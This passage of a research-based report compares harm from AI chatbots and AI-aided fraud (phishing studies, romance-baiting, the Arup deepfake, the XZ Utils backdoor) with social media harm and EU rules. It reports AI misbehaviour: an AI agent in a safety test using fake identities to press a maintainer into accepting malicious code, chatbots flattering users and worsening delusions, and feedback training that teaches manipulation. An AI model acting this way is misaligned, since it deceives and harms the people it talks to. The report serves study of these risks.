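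Chatbots may also prevent some breakdowns. TRT Haber reports that in a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 by the research organization RAND, 19% had asked a chatbot for psychological advice, up from 13% earlier in 2025. The great majority of them found the advice helpful. Some may have had nobody else to ask, and about 63% had told no one that they used AI this way. But their ratings are weak evidence of benefit, because Sharma and colleagues found that people also tend to approve of conversations that could harm them. If a chatbot prevented 15 of the 20 breakdowns and caused 10 new ones, the total would fall to 15, but the chatbot would still have seriously harmed ten people.

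The timing of the cases also suggests that changes to ChatGPT may have contributed. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, harm most often began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. But the timing could also reflect growing chatbot use and the opening of the support group's form that August, when people would have remembered recent events best. If GPT-4o's flattery caused many of the cases, new cases per user should have fallen since OpenAI retired the model. Hospitals could check this if their staff recorded chatbot use consistently.

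Chat logs might show whether a delusion was fully formed when the person first mentioned it to a chatbot or grew as the chatbot replied. Researchers at two Californian universities plan to compare patients' logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. On present evidence, chatbots have probably worsened some people's delusions, and it is plausible that they have triggered others. How often they do either is unknown.

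### Whether these cases count as small-scale harm

Each case is small in scale. If the claims about Soelberg are true, his conversations with ChatGPT would have been just as dangerous to him and his mother if nobody else had used it. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and with that many, even a very rare reaction will harm some people. It is therefore unclear whether a model with few users would also cause such harm.

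If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, it would harm about 900 people among 900 million users. Among 1,000 ordinary users, the chance that it would seriously harm anyone is about one in 1,000. By this arithmetic, the cases of serious harm result from mass deployment, and a small service is unlikely to cause any.

The answer changes if the 1,000 users are not ordinary. Suppose that only one person in 1,000 is susceptible and that all the harm falls on these people. To produce an average of one in a million, the rate among susceptible people must be one in 1,000. If r is the average rate, f the share of susceptible people in the general population and g their share among a service's n users, then

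$$\text{expected cases} = n \times r \times \frac{g}{f}$$

| Users | Share who are susceptible | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 900 million ordinary users | 0.1% | 900 |
| 1,000 ordinary users | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 users of a service that attracts vulnerable people | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 users selected for vulnerability | 100% | 1 |

Selecting for susceptibility raises the expected harm among 1,000 users by a factor of up to 1,000. If only one person in 10,000 were susceptible, the same average would mean a rate of one in 100 among susceptible people, and the last row would show ten cases.

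A chatbot can end up with many susceptible users without anyone predicting who is susceptible or intending harm. An app advertised to lonely people will attract such users, and a clinic that gives a chatbot to patients in crisis will enrol them. The feedback training that Williams and colleagues simulated does not change the mix of users, but it raises the rate of harm among the susceptible ones.

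The real rate of harm to chatbot users is unknown. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Nine incidents among 800 million users would be about one per 90 million users. That figure leaves out cases that never became public and non-fatal harms such as psychosis and job loss, but it may include deaths that ChatGPT did not cause.

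The rate also depends on the model. OpenAI says that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at 99%, if lapses occurred independently, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of at least one, although many lapses would be minor. Digital Trends cites independent research that found newer OpenAI models safer than GPT-4o. A small service that runs an older or open model may have none of these improvements, even if its users need them more than most.

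## Fraud and pressure on people with money, access or power

Someone who controls money, access or power can cause serious damage by believing one false message, even if they are no more susceptible than the average person. In the N × p × H account, even a small p matters for these high-leverage people because H is so large. AI can now write deceptive emails that ordinary staff click on, at a few cents per email, and it can win a stranger's trust over a week of texting. But two of the best-known attacks on high-leverage people had little to do with skill at argument. One relied on faked faces and the other on more than two years of human effort.

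### AI-written phishing

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to get people to click a harmful link, give up a password or send money. Spear phishing targets one recipient with a message tailored to them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. The estimate comes from Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, so it may be too high.

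AI has improved quickly at writing such emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that emails written by GPT-4 did better than ordinary phishing but much worse than emails written with an expert method. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that looked up each target online and wrote them a personal email. The 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, were told to expect targeted marketing emails. The table gives the share of people who clicked a link in these two trials and in the much larger one by Czybik and colleagues.

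| Trial | People | Generic phishing | Written by AI | Written by human experts or by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | About 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

In the 2024 trial, a fourth group received AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited, and 56% of the group clicked. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same click rates in a peer-reviewed journal.

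The tie between AI and human experts in that trial is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

Czybik and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their human writers also tailored emails to individuals. In their trial, which was part of a university's phishing-awareness training, the human-written emails got more than twice the click rate of the AI-written ones. However, the researchers used open models on their own computers and gave them only the first few search results for each person, so a criminal with a leading model might do better.

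A click also doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payoff, so they used figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35%. If 10% of people click and 2.35% of those clicks succeed, p is about one in 425. The hypothetical campaign that persuades one target in 20 would need a success rate about 21 times higher. But if each success cost the victim $1 million, the expected loss from 20 such emails would still be $47,000, and sending them would cost less than a dollar. This calculation assumes that a finance officer responds like an ordinary university email user and that her employer has no safeguards of its own.

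Older people may find it harder to recover from a loss, but the evidence doesn't show that they are easier to deceive with AI. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 (11%) clicked at least once. The study didn't compare the volunteers with younger people, or the AI-written emails with ordinary phishing emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

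### Why personal details help a deception

Tailoring added little to political arguments, but tailored emails written by AI got more than twice as many clicks as generic ones. This is probably because personal details make a fraudulent message seem genuine. A voter can judge an argument about taxes without knowing who wrote it, but an employee who gets an unexpected request has to decide whether it is real, and a correct mention of her current project is evidence that it comes from somebody she works with.

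In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers at four levels of personal detail. The lowest level mentioned only the person's workplace, and the highest added their role, a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the emails' rated convincingness by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that people said they would click by 28%, or about 7 points and a doubling of the odds from the lowest level to the highest. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found, from ratings of 35 AI-written emails, that people were less suspicious of the more personal ones.

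People in Francia and colleagues' study became more suspicious when details were wrong or out of place. This limits automated fraud, because models often make mistakes about people. In the 2024 trial, the AI tool built an accurate and useful profile for 88% of its targets, but 4% of its profiles described the wrong person.

All participants in Francia and colleagues' survey knew that the emails were fake, and they reported what they would do, not what they did. People reading a real inbox have less reason to look for tricks but also less time to notice convincing details. Czybik and colleagues' field trial is therefore better evidence that personal details make fake emails more effective, though the survey provides better evidence of why they do.

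### Trust over a week of texting

Most phishing works if the victim is distracted for a moment, but romance fraud takes weeks. It is therefore a better test of whether AI can do harm by giving one person sustained attention.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of fraud called romance-baiting. Criminals build a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then lead the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of the work takes place in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to write the messages.

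The researchers ran a seven-day experiment in which 22 volunteers each texted with two partners. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI system. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both partners tried to build trust through platonic conversation, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human on an overall score that combined several standard questionnaires (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and felt connection. One volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The AI's lead on how reliable the partner seemed was smaller and could be due to chance. About 46% of volunteers (roughly ten people) installed the app when the AI asked, compared with 18% (roughly four) when the human asked. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of all their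 messages to the AI.

The comparison favors the AI in some ways, because the human partners were doing a task at work, had no experience of fraud and faced none of the threats that drive people in the compounds. They also recommended a different app, a puzzle game instead of a productivity tool, so some of the gap in installations could be due to the apps. Ten of the 32 people who began the study dropped out, and the rest had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study can't measure how many strangers would have replied at all. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

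Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence so far that an AI can maintain a false identity for days and use the trust it gains to get people to act. The result also fits the relationship view better than the targeting view, because volunteers described the AI as attentive, kind and interested in them, and it did not find a clever argument for the app.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, most of them low-level workers and many of them victims of trafficking. The gangs choose targets who have money and are open to a new relationship, and drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts. They select for both a high h and a high p, based on what people tell them in conversation rather than on a psychological model. All 34 of the interviewees asked about AI since mid-2024 said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work,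 for tasks such as translating and drafting replies.

None of them described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and for now AI mostly helps human criminals write. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and building trust, which AI could in principle take over. Senior staff managed the stage when victims paid large sums, and insiders considered that stage too important to leave to software.

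### One deceived employee at Arup

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25.6 million to criminals in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024). He had joined a video call in which the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, realistic imitations generated by AI. Police said the criminals had made them from public recordings, Business Insider reports. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* notes that the company declined to confirm the reported loss.

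The case is an example of small-scale harm, because the criminals needed to deceive only one person. It also supports the premise that a few people control so much money that one bad decision by any of them can be very costly.

In the Arup case, AI supplied false evidence of identity, so the case does not support the premise that AI succeeds by arguing well. The employee had suspected that the first message, which mentioned a confidential transaction, was phishing. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that he dropped his doubts after the call because the people on it looked and sounded like his colleagues. Better reasons for the payment would not have resolved his doubt about who was asking for it.

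Impersonation is a form of manipulation, but it needs much less knowledge of the victim's mind than predictive persuasion does. The criminals had to know whom he would obey and what those people looked like. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they predicted his personality or adjusted to his moods, as Rosenberg fears AI assistants will do.

A written request had not persuaded the employee, so AI probably made a difference here that a skilled letter-writer could not. Before deepfakes, a criminal could fairly easily fake an email from a chief financial officer, but not a meeting with several familiar people. The employee realised the meeting was fake about a week later, when he contacted headquarters. If he had contacted them before the first transfer, the fraud would probably have failed.

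### Pressure on one software maintainer

An attacker can gain more from controlling software than from controlling a bank account. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years, one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how an attacker took advantage of this. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes to the project. In spring and summer 2022, two other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and reminded them that the project was an unpaid hobby. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the program directly.

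In February 2024, about 28 months after first contributing, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. Another developer, Andres Freund, discovered it less than five weeks later. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux and one regularly updated version, but apparently nobody had used it. LWN writes that the code could otherwise have spread to vast numbers of systems.

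Collin's h was large because he was a high-leverage person, and his p was large because overwork and illness had probably made him more susceptible than usual.

It is unclear how much the pressure contributed. Collin had already written in May 2022 that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future, before the harshest messages arrived in June. Jia Tan's months of good work may have persuaded him more than the complaints did. If so, the most effective part of the attack was real evidence of competence, which a filter for manipulative language would have missed.

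As far as anyone knows, humans ran this operation, and the pressure on Collin came before ChatGPT was released. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an AI agent in one of its security tests had used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but the testers had given it internet access and switched off some safety filters.

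### Leaders and officials

A minister, a general or the head of a large company could do far more damage than a finance officer, but there is very little evidence about AI persuading such people, and most claims about it are conjecture.

The known attacks on prominent people were deceptions carried out by humans. Heiding and colleagues mention the 2016 phishing attack on John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as an example of a single message with large political consequences. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on high-ranking staff at an American university that was meant to divert payments to an overseas account. The attack affected seven email accounts and cost the university an estimated $73,500, mostly in staff time.

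Researchers have shown that AI could prepare such attacks in bulk. Czybik and colleagues describe how Hazell used a language model to write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament. The project showed that writing the emails is cheap, but Hazell never sent them, so it did not test whether politicians would fall for them.

Trials on ordinary staff offer some reassuring hints that senior or well-known people may be no easier to phish than others. Bethany and colleagues sent simulated phishing to about 9,000 university employees and found AI-written emails as effective as those by communications professionals. Student workers were more likely to click a link and enter data than any other group, including administrators and senior staff. Czybik and colleagues found the highest click rates among people with a low to medium amount of public information about them, so having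 more may not make someone an easier target. Neither experiment focused on leaders, and prominent people may differ from others in many ways besides rank.

Changing a leader's mind by argument is different from getting a password. Suppose a minister asks a chatbot for a private opinion on a military crisis every evening, and whoever controls the chatbot wants escalation. The chatbot could leave out one option or exaggerate one danger, and the minister might later regard the decision as entirely his own. The laboratory experiments on hidden goals and selective facts suggest that this is possible, but they didn't involve people with expert advisers and a personal stake in the outcome. No public case shows that it has happened.

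Leaders also hear arguments from people with hidden interests all the time, and many rose to their positions by being good at resisting them. But leaders are busy, and their staff may be reluctant to question them. The head of an organization can also often waive a payment rule that a junior employee would usually need permission to break.

### Verification, second signatures and colleagues

The main objection to the targeting view is that one person's mistake is seldom enough to cause serious harm. A large company may require two people to approve a payment. A government department has lawyers and advisers, and a software project may ask several people to review a change. The attacker has to get past all of them.

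The value of a second signature depends on how independently the second person decides. If A is the event that the first person approves a fraudulent request and B is the event that the second does, then

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the chance that the second person approves a request that the first has already approved. Suppose each of them would approve a fraudulent request 20% of the time if they judged it alone. If they really do judge it alone, the chance of a loss falls from 20% to 4%. If the second person signs nine out of ten requests that a trusted colleague has already signed, it falls only to 18%.

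The Arup fraud shows how an attacker can fake this kind of reassurance. The employee saw what looked like several colleagues accepting the payment, and their presence made him less careful. A check works better if the attacker doesn't control it, such as a call to headquarters on a number the employee already has.

Colleagues also protect each other by reporting suspicious messages. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. According to Bethany and colleagues, warnings on emails made people less likely to fall for them, and employees' reports could collectively alert the company to phishing. The company cancelled one simulation, a fake request from the chief executive, because it caused too much confusion among staff.

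Employee reports work best against large campaigns, because one report lets the company warn or protect everyone else who got a similar email. A message sent to only one person has no other recipients who could report it, so this defence is weakest against small-scale attacks. The experiment used broad campaigns rather than carefully tailored ones.

Software can do some of this work. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 15%, which would make it useless in a busy office. Fraud that looks like friendship is much harder to catch. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial filters 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly flagged any, although one had caught nearly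 all the simulated tax scams.

The objection is strong where such checks exist and people follow them, but many people with money, access or power work without them. Collin had no second signatory. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that after the AISI incident, security specialists warned about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. A retired person with large savings may have no check except the bank. An 85-year-old retired physician, one of the volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had stopped the payment.

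### What cheaper attention changes

Skilled humans could already do most of this. Humans courted Collin, and in the trial by Czybik and colleagues, tailored emails written by humans still got more clicks than those written by AI. The common reply that AI lets attackers give patient individual attention to many more people at low cost is correct for some targets but not others.

The cost of researching the most lucrative targets was never much of an obstacle to fraud. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write a tailored email by hand, which costs about $20 at the average American wage they use. Their AI tool did it for about four cents. That saving matters little to a criminal who hopes to take $1 million from a finance officer.

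They calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but only for large audiences, assuming that each success brings in $136. Building the tool would cost about $16,000 in labor, and an attacker would have to contact roughly 2,900 to 54,000 people to recover that, depending on how often a click brings in money. An attacker who can buy or copy an existing tool would need far fewer targets to break even. The researchers name the attack on Podesta as an exception, since an attacker with one important target has little reason to automate.

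Lower costs do more to widen the range of people worth attacking. An attacker who wants money makes a profit on average only if p × h is greater than the cost c of each attempt, so a victim must have at least

$$h > \frac{c}{p}$$

If AI makes it cheaper to win a victim's trust, people with modest savings will be at risk of fraud that used to be worth attempting only against richer people. Suppose that winning someone's trust takes 100 hours at $5.47 an hour, the Russian average wage in Heiding and colleagues' model, and that one attempt in 50 succeeds. The fraud is then profitable only if the victim has more than about $27,000. If an AI could hold the same conversations for $20, that threshold would fall to $1,000. The 100 hours, the success rate and the $20 are invented, but with other numbers a lower cost per attempt would still lower the threshold.

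Gangs had not fully replaced trafficked workers with AI models when Gressel and colleagues finished their interviews in 2025. Insiders told them that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to the models. The researchers expect that to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. The gangs would then no longer need forced labour, but automation could also let them approach many more victims.

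Sparing attackers years of patient work may be AI's more important contribution to attacks like the one on XZ Utils. A capable programmer needed more than a year to win control of that project and more than two to plant the backdoor, and few attackers can commit that much skilled work to one target. If an AI could do the same work, an attacker could try to win the trust of a hundred maintainers at once. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%.

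That estimate is probably too high. Maintainers talk to each other and would soon become suspicious of a wave of helpful strangers. An AI would also have to contribute good work for months without drawing attention to itself, and there is no public case of one doing so. But a volunteer who maintains widely used software alone has much less protection than a finance officer at a large firm, and until now much of that protection has come from the amount of work needed to deceive them.

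## How this compares with the harm social media does through reach

Social media can do serious harm even when each post barely affects the people who see it, because a platform can show a post to millions. In the formula N × p × H, N is enormous for social media and p is usually tiny. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so it is a less certain benchmark than public debate suggests.

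### How platforms turn small effects into large totals

Platforms use software to predict which posts each user will click on, like or share, and put those posts at the top of the feed. A post that provokes reactions is therefore shown to more people, who add more reactions. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right party AfD than from the other German parties. It attributes this partly to engagement and partly to factors the researchers couldn't identify. The audit measured what people saw, so it doesn't show that the feed changed anyone's vote.

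Sharing can multiply an audience many times over. Suppose that n₀ people see a post directly and that each viewer, by sharing or reacting, brings in an average of r new ones. If r is less than 1, the total audience is

$$N = \frac{n_0}{1-r}$$

With 10,000 direct viewers and an r of 0.90, the post reaches 100,000 people. With an r of 0.95, it reaches 200,000. So a slightly more shareable post can do twice the damage without being more persuasive. If r is 1 or more, the post keeps spreading until there are no new people to reach.

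People also influence their friends. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues ran an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, which they described in *Nature* in 2012. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 600,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder. The researchers used public voting records to compare turnout among the groups.

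The reminder without pictures had no detectable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimated that the version with pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Together, that is roughly one extra vote for every 180 people who saw it. The estimate for friends is less certain because it adds up very small differences across a very large number of friendships. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found an increase in voting, even though such reminders usually have less effect when many campaigns are already urging people to vote.

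An extra vote is not a harm, but harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. The experiment also allows a rough comparison with AI. In the petition experiments, an AI conversation produced one extra signature for every five to eight people, an effect per person more than 20 times as large as the Facebook reminder's. To get 340,000 signatures at the lower rate, an AI would need about 2.7 million conversations of seven minutes each, or some 310,000 hours of people's time. If 60 million Facebook users looked at the reminder for five seconds each, that took about 83,000 hours. Voting and signing a petition are different acts, and the five seconds are a guess, but a weak message with a huge audience can evidently influence as many people as a stronger message that reaches fewer.

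### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Some of the best evidence of harm from social media involves no persuasive message. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006 (Medical Xpress, 2022). *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the staggered dates as a natural experiment, comparing changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that hadn't.

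Students' mental health declined by an average of about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, and more of them said poor mental health was affecting their academic work. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* gives the effect as a 7% increase in the likelihood of depression and a 20% increase for anxiety. These percentages are relative, so a 20% increase could mean a rise from 5 students in 100 to 6.

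A change of 0.085 standard deviations is small for any one student, but it can add many cases of serious disorder across a country. Suppose that symptoms follow a bell curve, that 5% of students are above the threshold for a serious disorder, and that everyone's symptoms get worse by this amount. The share above the threshold then rises to 5.9%, adding more than 90,000 cases among 10 million students. An ordinary trial would need over 2,000 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change.

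The design assumes that, without Facebook, students at colleges that got it early would have fared the same as students at colleges that got it later. This is open to question because Harvard, Columbia, Stanford and Yale got it early, although the researchers compared changes over time and not just the two groups of colleges. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause is that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook didn't introduce its central news feed until September 2006, so the ranking of posts can't explain the result. Today's platforms are very different, so the result may not carry over to them.

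### Political attitudes that barely move

Experiments that changed people's social media feeds have mostly found very little effect on political attitudes. Around the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers changed what tens of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users. They found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts, and in another experiment replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Neither change reduced polarization. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, likewise reports that showing people fewer like-minded sources and fewer reshares did not make their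 opinions less polarized.

In another experiment, researchers paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts, most for only a week and the rest for the six weeks before the election. The longer break reduced political activity online but had no significant effect on polarization, turnout or whether people thought the election was legitimate. It also made people feel slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

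These findings weaken the claim that feeds change political views on a large scale, but they don't refute it. The experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. If ranking makes politicians angrier or changes what newspapers print, that affects everyone, so comparing users with and without changed feeds can't reveal it. The experiments also lasted six weeks or three months, which is short compared with a decade of use. Critics have pointed out that Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, so the normal feed may have been less harmful than usual.

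Changing how prominently a feed shows hostile political posts can affect how users feel about the other party. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment, published by Piccardi and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days without the platform's help. Users' dislike of the other party grew when the extension moved posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes up the feed, and fell when it moved them down. Their feelings shifted by roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale.

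In the months around the 2024 election, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts, four of them designed to reduce polarization. It reports that better ranking can reduce polarization without lowering engagement on platforms. But survey responses fell from 16,823 at signup to 3,739 in January 2025, and people who stay in a study for months may differ from those who drop out.

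A 2-point shift is far smaller than the 13-point shift seen in people who talked with an AI. But the two figures measure different things, and feelings about a rival party are probably harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar policy. A feed can also influence people again every day.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar is the strongest evidence that social media's reach can contribute to a catastrophe. In 2017, the country's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators estimated that at least 10,000 people died. They concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Later that year, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using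 its platform to incite violence.

Nobody can say how many people would have died without Facebook. Soldiers carried out most of the killing, and hatred of the Rohingya was much older than social media. The evidence consists of posts, testimony and the army's covert Facebook accounts, and no experiment could separate Facebook's contribution from the other causes. But if Facebook was responsible for only one death in 100, that would be at least 100 deaths, far more than the known lawsuits attribute to chatbots.

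Most of the dead had not been persuaded by the posts. A finance officer who doubts a message can protect her company, but doubting the posts could not protect a Rohingya family when its neighbours and the army believed them. In such a case, H depends on how many people share a belief, because a crowd or an army can do harm that one convinced person can't.

### The two mechanisms side by side

| | Social media harm through reach | Small-scale harm from AI |
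|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Often millions | One person, or a few dozen targets |
| Effect per person | Usually tiny: one extra vote per 180 people, and little measurable change in political attitudes | Larger in experiments: one extra signature per five to eight people; unknown for severe harm |
| Who is hurt | Users, but also people who never saw the posts | Mainly the person contacted, sometimes their family or employer |
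| Duration | Slow, through years of daily use, with sudden outbreaks | From one message to months of conversation; a loss can outlast the belief that caused it |
| Visibility to outsiders | Public posts, though each person's feed is private | A private conversation; outsiders may see only the loss |
| Who can intervene | Platforms, regulators, journalists and users who answer back | Developers, banks, colleagues, relatives and clinicians |

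The difference in visibility matters most for oversight. Investigators in Myanmar could read what people had posted, and an auditor can collect social media feeds from test accounts. With a chatbot, the user and the company may have the only records. However, harm to one person can be easier to stop than a slight worsening of millions of people's mental health, because a bank can block a payment and a friend can question a delusion.

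The table doesn't show which mechanism does more harm in total. On current evidence, social media has probably made life slightly worse for many more people than chatbots are known to have severely harmed. But chatbots are newer, and records of their effects on individuals are poor.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Social media platforms influence people individually as well. A ranked feed uses the same predictive loop as the clinic's blood-pressure reminders, but to choose posts. Advertisers can also choose whom to target, as Cambridge Analytica's clients hoped to do.

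Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died in 2017 after platforms recommended material about depression and self-harm to her, some of which she hadn't asked for. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal way". This was small-scale harm by the test used in this comparison, because the material would have been just as dangerous to her if nobody else had seen it.

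Chatbots now have audiences as large as those of social media. One training decision can change hundreds of millions of private conversations at once, as happened when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Each conversation may harm only the person in it, but the harms share a cause, which the developer can remove everywhere with another update. A political slant in a popular chatbot could also shift millions of users slightly in the same direction, which is how social media might affect an election. The chatbot wouldn't have to compete for these users' attention, because they have already chosen to use it.

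Chatbots still lack social media's ability to multiply an effect by passing it between friends. Most of the effect in Facebook's voting experiment came through friends, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot affects other people only if the user acts on it or passes it on. Someone with a delusion may have trouble convincing others of it, but a false claim about tax or medicine that sounds useful could spread much further.

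### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

A rule based on audience size can miss harm that depends on who the users are, though regulators have good reasons to focus mostly on large services. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this tier.

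OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and reduce systemic risks from ChatGPT, including risks to elections, children and users' physical and mental well-being. These risks can all arise without a public message, so in principle OpenAI would have to consider whether ChatGPT worsens delusions in a small number of users.

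The designation could also give outsiders some of the evidence they lack. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will need independent audits and that approved researchers will be able to request data on systemic risks. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a group that size would include about 1,600 cases, far more than any trial could produce.

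But it isn't clear that the duties extend to the conversations where the harm would happen. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and the chat function doesn't always search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission will have to settle this through its supervision.

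Smaller services are exempt from these duties. Suppose a companion app has 500,000 users in the EU and seriously harms one in 1,000, perhaps because it attracts lonely people. It would harm 500 people, as many as a service with 50 million users that seriously harms one in 100,000. Only the larger service would have to assess systemic risks and submit to an audit, though each user of the smaller one is 100 times as likely to be seriously harmed.

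Apps that offer only private conversation with an invented character might stay outside the top tier however much they grew, because they neither search the web nor let users publish content. The Commission cited web search to justify its decision on ChatGPT, and users' ability to publish content to justify its decisions on Reddit and Roblox.

### The AI Act's test of significant harm

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, because Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems regardless of how many people use them. The European Commission explained the ban in guidelines of February 2025, which set out four conditions that must all hold:

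- A company or person puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

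Harm to one person can be enough under the guidelines, which give the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to an individual's personal data. Authorities normally assess how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a specific person when the manipulation is highly personal. The harm doesn't have to be intended, and the guidelines expressly mention systems that learn to manipulate because human feedback rewards it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate in this way.

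The guidelines say that authorities judging whether harm is significant should consider how many people it affects, along with its severity, duration and reversibility and how vulnerable the victims are. But the guidelines also say that the effect on individuals must be significant in every case. An AI system that moved the opinions of 50 million people by half a point each would probably not meet that test, even if the total effect decided an election. The ban is therefore much better suited to the harm that audience thresholds miss than to harm through reach.

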